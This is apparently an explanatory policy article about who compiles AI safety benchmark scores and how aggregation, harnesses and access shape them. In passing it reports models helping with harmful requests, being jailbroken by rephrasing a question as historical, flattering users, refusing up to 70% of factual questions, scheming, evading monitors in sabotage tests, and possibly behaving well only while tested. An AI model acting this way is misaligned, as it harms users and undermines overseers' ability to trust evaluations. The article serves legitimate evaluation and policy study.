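# Who should compile and publish AI safety benchmark scores, and how compilers are kept independent

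## What it takes to turn tests into a published safety score

AI safety benchmark scores are numbers, grades or ranks that summarise how AI models behave in tests for harm, such as whether a model will help with a weapon, deceive its user or fall for a trick that gets round its safeguards. Developers publish scores for their own models. Government institutes, non-profits, industry consortia and companies publish them for many models at once, so that buyers, journalists and officials can compare them. People in AI policy disagree about which of these bodies should publish scores, and about what keeps a publisher independent of the companies whose models it scores. Much of the disagreement arises because almost every step between the test and the published score allows choices that can change the result.

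A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. *BetterBench*, a 2024 assessment of 24 benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, adopts a definition that also requires a community of researchers to have taken up the test as a shared framework. A company's private test for comparing this year's model with last year's does not meet that requirement.

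A developer is the company or group that builds a model. An evaluator is an organisation that runs tests on a model, whether or not it publishes a comparison. One example is Gray Swan, a company that says in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* that it builds the adversarial tests developers use to measure risk before a release. A compiler gathers or produces benchmark scores for many models and publishes them side by side, and it may see only the models' replies. An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims using information the public does not have, which may include internal records, and it may never publish a score.

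One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, both attacks models and ranks them (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The seven experts on the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grade companies from public documents, other people's benchmark results and a survey, and run no tests themselves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have employee-like access at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which brings them close to an auditor's position.

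### From test to graded answer

Reuel and colleagues divide the life of a single benchmark into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. A compiler handles many benchmarks and many models, so its work has more steps: choosing the tests, getting access to the models, fixing the harness (the software, tools and settings with which a model runs), running and grading the tests, combining the scores, publishing them, correcting errors, and retiring what is out of date.

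Choosing the tests means deciding what counts as safety, and there is no agreed list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found both technical failures and problems with what the tests can show at all. The Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has six tests, according to the *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that announced it in late 2025. They include one for overconfidence on hard academic questions and one for harmful acts in text adventure games. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve categories of hazard but only in exchanges of one prompt and one reply, so a model that refuses at first and gives way after ten messages of coaxing could still do well on it.

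In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), EuroSafeAI, a non-profit research organisation, linked existing benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to four risk categories in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It then kept the 19 benchmarks it judged to give the clearest evidence, and it concedes that reasonable experts may disagree with the mapping. Such choices can give the same company very different results. xAI, which develops the Grok models, came third of nine in EuroSafeAI's index, which scores how models respond to prompts, but received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute's panel, which also weighs a company's governance and safety plans.

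A compiler also needs access to the model, usually through an API, a connection over which a program sends prompts and receives replies. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports only models it can test, which excludes those that developers keep for internal use. A few evaluators get earlier access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked from snapshots supplied before release, though these may differ from the product that customers later use. Several companies may host the same public model, and The Decoder, reporting on a study by Epoch AI, attributed the widest swings in score to the choice of API provider.

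A score can depend as much on how the test is run as on the model. In the same study, on a test of repairing real software, changing the scaffold (the program that steers the model and gives it tools) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Scores can differ even on a plain question-and-answer test. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings but cannot trace it further, because those who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are.

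These examples come from capability tests, but safety tests have the same problem, and a shared name can hide it. HarmBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests. HELM, a long-running set of leaderboards from Stanford, sends each request to the model directly, whereas the original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 methods of attack and uses a different grader, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*. Two publishers could each print a correct HarmBench score for the same model, with one measuring how it responds to direct requests and the other how well it resists attacks.

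The compiler then runs the tests and grades the answers. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Epoch AI repeats most of its runs and shows the margin of error. Most of the benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed did not report statistical significance, so readers cannot tell whether one model's lead is real or due to chance. Grading rules also affect scores. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and under that rule one older model scored 15% on a test where random guessing earns 25%.

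Safety tests are often harder to grade, because someone must decide whether a free-form reply is harmful. MLCommons uses a set of specialised evaluator models for this. Emmerson and colleagues used two general-purpose models as judges wherever a benchmark had no fixed answer, and compared a sample of their grades with those of two people who graded blind. The judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect) of 0.78 to 0.82. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to grade 12 of the sampled replies. The judges come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models lead the resulting index, so the index's credibility depends heavily on the comparison with human graders.

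Emmerson and colleagues also dealt with contamination, which occurs when test items appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. They excluded each item's published wording from the final score and counted only reworded versions and simulated work settings. In a blind check, 83% of the sampled rewrites kept the original harm. That is a fair result, but about one in six tested something else.

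### Averages, worst cases and grades

Aggregation is the rule that turns many test results into one score, grade or rank. Suppose two models each take three safety tests, with 100 as the best possible score.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 40 | 73.3 | 40 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Model A leads 73.3 to 70 on the average, but Model B leads 70 to 40 on the worst case. Both rankings come from the same answers, and neither involves cheating or error. Which rule is better depends on what the score is for. Attackers look for a model's weakest point, which favours the worst-case rule. But that rule lets one badly made test or one unlucky run decide the whole result.

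An average can hide a low score in real results too. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives xAI's Grok 4 an average of 0.84 out of 1 over five tests. Grok 4 scored 0.92 or higher on four of them and 0.40 on the fifth, HarmBench. A reader who saw only the averages would think Grok 4 was a little behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 0.91, and would not learn that Gemini scored 0.65 on HarmBench.

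"Worst case" also has more than one meaning. In the example above, it means the lowest test score. Emmerson and colleagues instead take a model's lowest score on each question, across all its rewordings and scenarios, and average those minimums. Across 18 models, this rule gave scores 14 to 37 points lower than a plain average did. Part of that gap is arithmetic. An extra rewording can lower a question's minimum but never raise it, so choosing how many rewordings to include is also a judgement.

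A compiler may also decide that a dangerous answer matters more when it comes from a more capable model. EuroSafeAI's dashboard lets users set the weight of capability with a slider, using the formula

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Take one model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and a second with a safety score of 70 and a capability of only 20. At w = 0 capability plays no part and the first model leads, 80 to 70. At w = 0.5 the second leads by about 75 to 57. The first model behaves better, but a lapse by it could do more damage, and no test result can settle how to trade the one against the other.

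A compiler that issues grades must also choose what to grade against. MLCommons sets most of its five grades relative to a reference system. A model earns "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as the reference, and "Fair" if it gives more than that. A model with 2.5% violating replies is therefore Good if the reference has 2%, but only Fair if the reference has 1%. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, fewer than 0.1% violating replies. The Future of Life Institute instead asks its experts to grade against absolute standards, but lets each expert decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and then averages their grades.

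### Publishing, correcting and retiring

A compiler with a finished table of results still has to decide what to show. MLCommons removed the names of the systems from the results in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, in line with its policy for benchmarks still in development. Readers could see how well models in general withstood attack, but not which one to avoid. Epoch AI lets readers open the full record of a model's answers for most of the tests it runs, but blocks the automated programs that collect training data from reaching those records.

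The wording of a published score also matters. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore their dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the volunteers judged their own understanding, so the true gap could be wider. The result suggests that a caveat on a methods page does little for someone who has already seen a letter grade.

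Errors come to light after publication. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) published a leaderboard of Arabic-language tests in December 2025. On 3 June 2026 the team added a notice that a bug had left out the background passage for some questions in two of the seven tests, so models had to answer without the text they were being asked about. A second version corrected this, which slightly changed some scores. The original article keeps the old results, with the notice underneath. Because the team numbered each version and disclosed the fault, readers can work out which figures they are citing, which they could not do if a compiler replaced figures silently.

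Benchmarks also become less useful when they are saturated, meaning that nearly every model scores close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. One speaker in Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most AI benchmarks stay useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* classifies the test of that name, a set of 100 blunt requests, as saturated, and the six models with HELM scores in the Future of Life Institute's list all scored 0.92 or more on it. Including a saturated test in an average raises weak models' results more than strong models'. Without SimpleSafetyTests, Grok 4's average would drop from 0.84 to 0.82, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5 would hardly change. But if compilers remove the test, the new averages can't be compared directly with those from earlier years.

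An entire compiler can become outdated in the same way. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept HELM's code and leaderboards online since 1 June 2026 without adding new evaluations. This affects other publishers, such as the Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) lists two HELM benchmarks among its indicators of safety performance.

### How safety scores differ from capability scores

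Everything so far also applies to some degree to scores for coding or mathematics, but those are far more common than safety scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compared the results that leading developers report. Almost all reported results on the well-known capability benchmarks. Most cells in the matching table for safety and related qualities were empty, and only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the tests. Developers do test for safety internally, as Stanford HAI points out, but they rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks. Public comparison sites such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis also devote the vast majority of their evaluations to capability.

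One likely reason is that buyers pay less for safety scores. A firm that picks a better coding model keeps the benefit. If a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, the harm falls on the public, so the firm that bought the model has little reason to pay for a warning. Buyers do have a reason to pay when they are the ones at risk, such as when an attacker could turn a company's own chatbot against it. This fits with F5 Labs, a security vendor, ranking models in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

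A bad safety result can hurt a developer's reputation as well as its sales. When the Future of Life Institute released its grades in July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the three companies that had failed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) observes that where regulation is still unsettled, reputational risk often remains a key motive for safety measures. The main hope behind public scores is that this risk will push developers to take such measures, but it may also lead them to withhold results, dispute them or try to influence them.

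Some test content is dangerous to publish. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts in search of reusable jailbreaks that would make a model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and it withheld some of its jailbreaks. Compilers of capability scores also keep questions secret, but mostly to stop models from being trained on them, and a leaked mathematics problem doesn't endanger anyone. Publishing a working jailbreak in enough detail for outsiders to check the score would also let criminals use it.

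Safety scores are also harder to interpret than capability scores. Capability results tend to agree, so a single average loses relatively little information. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between 17 benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Safety and related qualities can conflict. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training to improve one of them, such as privacy or fairness, consistently made others worse. A model may also be able to appear harmless when it isn't, whereas it can't fake solving an equation. Evaluators told NPR they worry that a model may recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

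### The main compilers in late 2026

HELM is no longer an active compiler, and Gray Swan mainly does evaluations for developers. The clearest government example is the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested models since November 2023 and released its first public analysis of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Compiler | Type of body | What it publishes | Runs the tests itself? |
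|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Industry consortium | AILuminate: five-level safety grades for chat systems, overall and by hazard | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Research non-profit | AI Security Leaderboard: estimated cost of breaking each model's safeguards | Yes |
| EuroSafeAI (Emmerson and colleagues) | Research non-profit | Systemic Risk Index: scores and letter grades in four risk categories | Yes, with items from public benchmarks |
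| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | AI Dashboard: two capability rankings and a Risk Index | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Non-profit | AI Safety Index: letter grades for nine companies | No |
| Epoch AI | Research non-profit | Benchmarking hub, almost entirely on capability | Some; it collects the rest from other leaderboards and original sources |
| Artificial Analysis | Company | Model comparisons, mostly on capability, with a test of false answers | Yes |
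| UK AISI | Government institute | Trends across the models it has tested | Yes |

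## The case for developers publishing their own scores

Most of the benchmark scores that people quote come from developers, who publish them in a model report or system card when they release a model. Outside compilers usually start work only afterwards. Supporters of this arrangement argue that nobody else can test a model as early or as thoroughly. Critics reply that developers' scores are hard to compare, and that a company should not choose the tests by which the public judges it.

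### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

A developer can test versions of a model that outsiders rarely see, such as early snapshots, versions without safety training and models kept for internal use. It can also read the model's private reasoning, the text generated before the answer. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), this reasoning helped the company find a fault in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in repairing real software. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes, which is a sign of contamination. Someone who saw only the finished code would have counted the task as a genuine success.

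A developer can also test a model during training, fix the problems it finds and test again before the public has access. A compiler that depends on the public API can only warn people about a model they may already be using. If the developer has released the weights (the files that make up the model), it can't take them back from people who have downloaded them.

The people who trained a model are the most likely to get its best performance in a test, which researchers call elicitation. This depends on finding the prompts and tools that suit the model. In Epoch AI's study, changing only the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, moved one model's coding score by up to 15 points. Poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is, because a patient criminal may get more out of it than the tester did.

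Tests for dangerous knowledge need secure handling. A tester may want a version of the model without its safeguards, and that version's answers could help someone build a weapon. Every extra organisation that holds such material is another place it could leak from.

Testing is also expensive, and developers can pay for it. To check SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. A small non-profit would struggle to do that for even one benchmark.

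The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sets out much of this case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It argues that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. It sees three uses for outsiders: confirming the company's results, testing the model with their own methods, and supplying expertise or staff the company lacks. It would give outsiders only the information they need, and only after they have shown they can protect it. The Forum also points to a shortage of people who combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

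The Forum's members have an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it lets them decide when to call in outsiders and how much to show them. But the report also contains evidence for the other side. The Forum acknowledges that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, including errors in how the developer ran them and biases in the scoring. It also concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare. And its argument is about the tests that inform a company's own decisions, which a developer could keep running while someone else published the comparison.

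*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, reaches a more mixed verdict. It considers who should write a test, though it notes that writing, running and interpreting one can be hard to separate. Some of its criteria concern the risk: how specialised the expertise must be, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent it is, and how far the tester's incentives match the aim of preventing harm. Others concern the method: the depth of access to the model, the cost, the technical skill, and how easily a public body could verify that the test works.

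Developers do well on access, skill and cost, but badly on incentives. Thurnherr and colleagues treat verification as a partial remedy, because a conflict of interest does less damage if a government could spot a bad test. They also distinguish paying for the work from carrying it out. Companies stand to gain the most from advanced AI, so there is a case for making them bear most of the cost, but letting them do the work creates a conflict of interest.

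The memo applies the criteria to three examples, and does not give the job to companies alone in any of them. It favours government institutes for testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information as well as deep access to the model. It recommends funding several third parties, and possibly also requiring companies to develop some verifiable tests, for testing whether a model helps people misuse unclassified biological knowledge and for a test on cyberattacks. The first example also weakens the argument from security, since private firms cannot access the most sensitive material.

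### One benchmark, several sets of rules

Even a developer that tests its own models with great care may produce scores that readers can't compare with other developers' scores. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (Arnav, 2026), a LessWrong post, compares how the leading developers ran SWE-bench Verified. Benjamin Arnav noticed the differences while writing OpenAI's post on that benchmark's faults.

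| Model | Tasks used | Trials averaged | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | — | Three tools, including one for planning |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 500 | — | No planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 5 | Apparently as for Claude 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
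| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | 4 | Later OpenAI models kept the 477 tasks |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently 500 | 10 | Three tools, none for planning |

OpenAI's use of 477 tasks instead of the full 500 could noticeably change a model's score. Suppose a model solves 382 of the 477, or 80.1%. Its score on the full 500 could be as low as 76.4% if it failed all 23 missing tasks, or as high as 81.0% if it solved them all. That 4.6-point range is large compared with the progress developers were reporting. According to OpenAI, the best score on the benchmark rose 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before February 2026.

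The number of trials matters less here because it does not change the expected score. Averaging 25 trials instead of 5 cuts the random error between runs by a factor of about 2.2. Turning reasoning on or removing a tool can change the expected score, as can changing the number of attempts in majority voting, where the model answers each question many times and its most common answer counts. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI went from 64 votes per question for o1 to 8 for o3, and later added tools.

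These changes make it hard to compare a company's new models even with its old ones. Arnav found only two comparable entries in Anthropic's table of SWE-bench Verified results for Claude Opus 4.6, both for earlier Claude models.

Arnav attributes this to the chaotic weeks before a launch rather than to dishonesty. If some of ten planned trials fail for technical reasons, a team under pressure may report an average of five. There is also a respectable argument for letting each developer use its own set-up, because companies train models to work with particular tools and customers will use them that way. A developer could publish one score from its preferred set-up and another from a common one, so that readers can also compare models.

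These differences show how much methods can vary even on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark with public tasks and automatic marking. They do not show that any safety score is wrong, but safety tests are often private and harder to mark, so their methods have more room to vary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from biology. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The company wanted a harder and more realistic test and may well have got one, but, as with HarmBench, two scores with the same name then measure different things.

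### Companies as authors of their own tests

A common method would not settle who decides what to test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that build and sell AI also play a leading part in designing and promoting the tests others use to judge it. They use the results to advertise their products, and the results also serve as evidence for or against regulation.

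Abdu and Jacobs compare AI benchmarks with technical standards, such as those for medical devices or food safety. A standard gets its authority from experts and affected groups agreeing on what a product should do. Testers then check products against it. In AI the tests have come first, and often there is no agreed standard to test against. A company can write a benchmark for "safety" or "fairness", report a good score and sound as though it had met a standard, even if no outsider had a say in what those words mean. Because there is so little agreement on what makes a good test, companies can also choose the ones that suit them.

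The essay relies mostly on what companies and governments have said about testing. It quotes OpenAI's description of itself as "leading the way in safety", supported by the company's own work on bias, elections and child safety. Such statements show how companies use tests to claim authority, but they do not show that tests written by companies give more flattering scores than tests written by others, which would require comparing the two. Abdu and Jacobs also do not think formal standards would be enough, because industry has often dominated standards bodies too. They want agreed standards to come before the tests, and a process that represents the public as well as the companies.

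The history of SWE-bench Verified offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers filter an earlier set of tasks, and the industry adopted it. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, and these flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. It also found signs of contamination in all three models it probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to move to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken, and withdrew that recommendation.

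OpenAI deserves credit for the skill and candour of this work. It would have been easier to keep quoting rising scores. But it also stood to gain, because many of the flawed tasks rejected correct answers and so made its models look worse than they were. Throughout, OpenAI was telling its rivals which test to use and when to drop it, while its own models competed with theirs.

### Agreed methods and fuller reports

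To make scores comparable, Arnav suggests that developers agree on common rules for running public benchmarks, retest both current and older models, and publish the results in a joint report that every participating company signs. Arnav proposes this as a stopgap until outside organisations can test models at least a week before release. It would remove differences such as testing on 477 tasks versus 500, and no company would have to hand over an unreleased model. However, the companies would still choose the benchmarks, and any of them could decline to take part.

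Another reply is to let methods vary but make developers describe them properly. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups. A reviewer gives a model report one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each it partly meets and none for the rest.

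| Group | Examples of what the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test concerns; what score would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | How many questions the model faced; how the developer chose any subset; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were active; the techniques used to draw out its abilities |
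| Performance | Typical or best scores; the margin of error; the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | What the results imply about risk; what evidence would overturn that conclusion; how long staff had to study the results before release; any notable disagreements |

STREAM requires all of this to appear in a single document, so a developer can't leave readers to find details in the benchmark's original paper. It lets a developer omit dangerous details from the public report if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body.

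If someone extended STREAM to coding, a rule like the one on subsets would require OpenAI to explain its choice of 477 tasks. STREAM currently covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to adapt to other fields. The larger limitation is that STREAM is a standard for the report, not the test. A developer could run a badly flawed test, describe it in full and get top marks. Two developers could also both comply while using different tools and questions. Knowing why the two scores weren't comparable would help readers, but they still couldn't tell which model was safer.

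### Developers testing each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, which is closer to an outside check than a developer testing its own. Both published their results on 27 August. They ran the tests through the public APIs, with some of the external safety filters relaxed to keep them from blocking the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest part of the work, a version of Claude played the user and invented difficult situations, in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude then scored the transcripts for behaviour such as helping with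 misuse, flattering the user or encouraging delusions. Other tests covered blackmail and the ability to carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing.

Anthropic's team found no model "egregiously misaligned", but saw worrying behaviour in all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harmful requests, including for drug recipes and attack plans, and often a direct request was enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery. Anthropic also published an inconvenient result, that o3 matched or beat its own best public models on most of the tests.

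OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The Claude models were the best at following system instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, and could be tricked into answering a harmful question if it was rephrased as one about the past. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more things up. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming.

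The exercise also gave some support to the argument about expertise. Anthropic's team used its own software, built for Claude, in which models had to write out their tool calls as plain text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly because of that format. The team had to leave out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the software, and could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. A small compiler will probably have more trouble testing developers' models than these researchers at a leading AI company had with a rival's.

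OpenAI had a similar problem with grading. In one jailbreak test, a landlord who despised children, old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination, and the automatic grader counted that as a success. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants without refusing, and the grader marked it as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test. Some of OpenAI's other tests reused attacks its staff had designed against its own models, so they could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

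Both companies disclosed these problems and warned against precise comparisons. The exercise produced two useful lists of faults but no common ranking. It covered only models already on sale and did not test the extra safeguards in products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out, so they were already partly out of date. No other developer took part, and participation was voluntary, so a developer with more to hide could have declined.

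The companies do not appear to have published a second round. When they reported their results, Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to be a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of coordination and staff must learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought that releasing test materials publicly would be easier to extend. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, but wanted more standardised software before another attempt, and named the American and British government AI institutes among the independent evaluators best placed to help.

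## The case for one common body

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, they produced two lists of faults and no ranking, partly because each company used its own methods. A single body that tested every model the same way could produce a ranking. Supporters of such a body disagree about whether it should be a government agency, an industry consortium or a coordinator that assigns the testing to private firms, but they mostly make the same four arguments.

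One argument for a common body is that it would make scores comparable. If one body chooses the questions, the software and the grading rules, any difference between two models' scores comes from the models or from chance. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) points out that nobody ensures that the major models are all tested on the same safety benchmarks. It cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024.

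A single body can also more easily guard a held-out test set, which is a set of test items that a compiler keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. Suppose ten organisations hold the same items, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that the items stay secret that year is about 60%, compared with 95% if only one organisation holds them. If the ten organisations each wrote their own test instead, a leak would spoil only one of the ten, while a leak from a single body would spoil the only test.

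A single body avoids paying for the same tests repeatedly. If ten compilers each test 30 models, they carry out 300 rounds of testing, while one compiler carries out 30. Developers save effort too. In early 2025, the American government chose Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and also tests models, as an outside evaluator. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company gave as a selling point that a developer could test its model once and share the results with a network of government institutes.

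The fourth argument is that having only one compiler prevents score shopping, where a developer chooses the compiler that gives it the best score. A compiler that wants a developer's business has a reason to be lenient, and economists have looked for this effect in credit ratings and other markets.

Protecting a shared test set and saving money are reasons to use a single tester. Several testers could still produce comparable scores by using a common method, and a neutral party could stop developers from choosing among them.

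### Car crash tests as a precedent

Supporters often compare AI models to cars. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), MLCommons president Peter Mattson likens them to cars and planes, which also need industry-standard tests. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh open the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) by observing that nobody would rely on car makers' own safety assessments.

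Euro NCAP, Europe's best-known crash-test programme, has rated new cars since 1997 with the backing of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. It crashes cars under published procedures and awards each model up to five stars. The rating is separate from the legal approval a car needs before sale, so a manufacturer may sell a one-star car, but buyers can look up its rating. Public AI safety scores would also work mainly through buyers and reputation. American car buyers, by contrast, can consult two sets of crash tests, one from the government and one from an institute that insurers fund.

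A common tester would have a harder job with AI models than with cars. Euro NCAP can tell manufacturers exactly how it will crash their cars, because a car strengthened for that crash usually protects people better in similar ones. A developer that trains on published prompts may only teach its model to handle those prompts. An AI compiler therefore has to keep much of its test secret, so outsiders have a harder time checking its work.

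A tester can also buy the same car as any customer, but an AI developer can change a model's filters or instructions after a test, and a tester needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Unlike a crash barrier, someone attacking a model looks for its weak point and tries something else when the first attempt fails.

Researchers can compare crash-test results with injuries in real accidents, but AI testers have much less real-world evidence to compare with their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Tests of models that act as agents can also miss serious mistakes if they check only the outcome. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to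 evaluate agents, gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process.

The precedent shows that a single public rating can work once people broadly agree on how to test. In AI, a common body would have to choose a method while researchers still disagree about what works.

### A government tester

In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testing programme with several of the features that supporters of a common body want. AITE tests models on blind data, which the developers have never seen. NIST (2026) lists neutrality and preventing contamination among the programme's purposes.

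Organisations can take part in two ways. A data provider supplies an original dataset that others can't obtain, along with a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Anyone who accepts the rules may ask to join. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. In the early phases, it chooses datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects from them.

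NIST plans to publish the results on a leaderboard that names each model and gives the dataset, task, score and a measure of uncertainty. That is more than many safety evaluators publish. But NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to assume that a model will do equally well on new data, and state that a result is not an endorsement.

The first three tasks cover quantum dots, genomics and events in video, and none of them tests AI safety. NIST files the video task under "public safety", but the task measures how well a model analyses images, not whether the model behaves safely. The programme is also small, having started with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases, but has set no dates for them. NIST also intends to handle sensitive but unclassified data, so the programme might host some safety tests later.

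Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does the government's safety testing. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and it used to publish reports on what models could do and how they compared. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing these reports while they implemented a new executive order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

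Associated Press reported that the centre still wasn't publishing five months later. It had no permanent head, after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

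The reporting contains no example of an altered score, but a compiler also fails if it stops publishing. If CAISI had been the only organisation comparing models, the public would have had no new comparisons after June.

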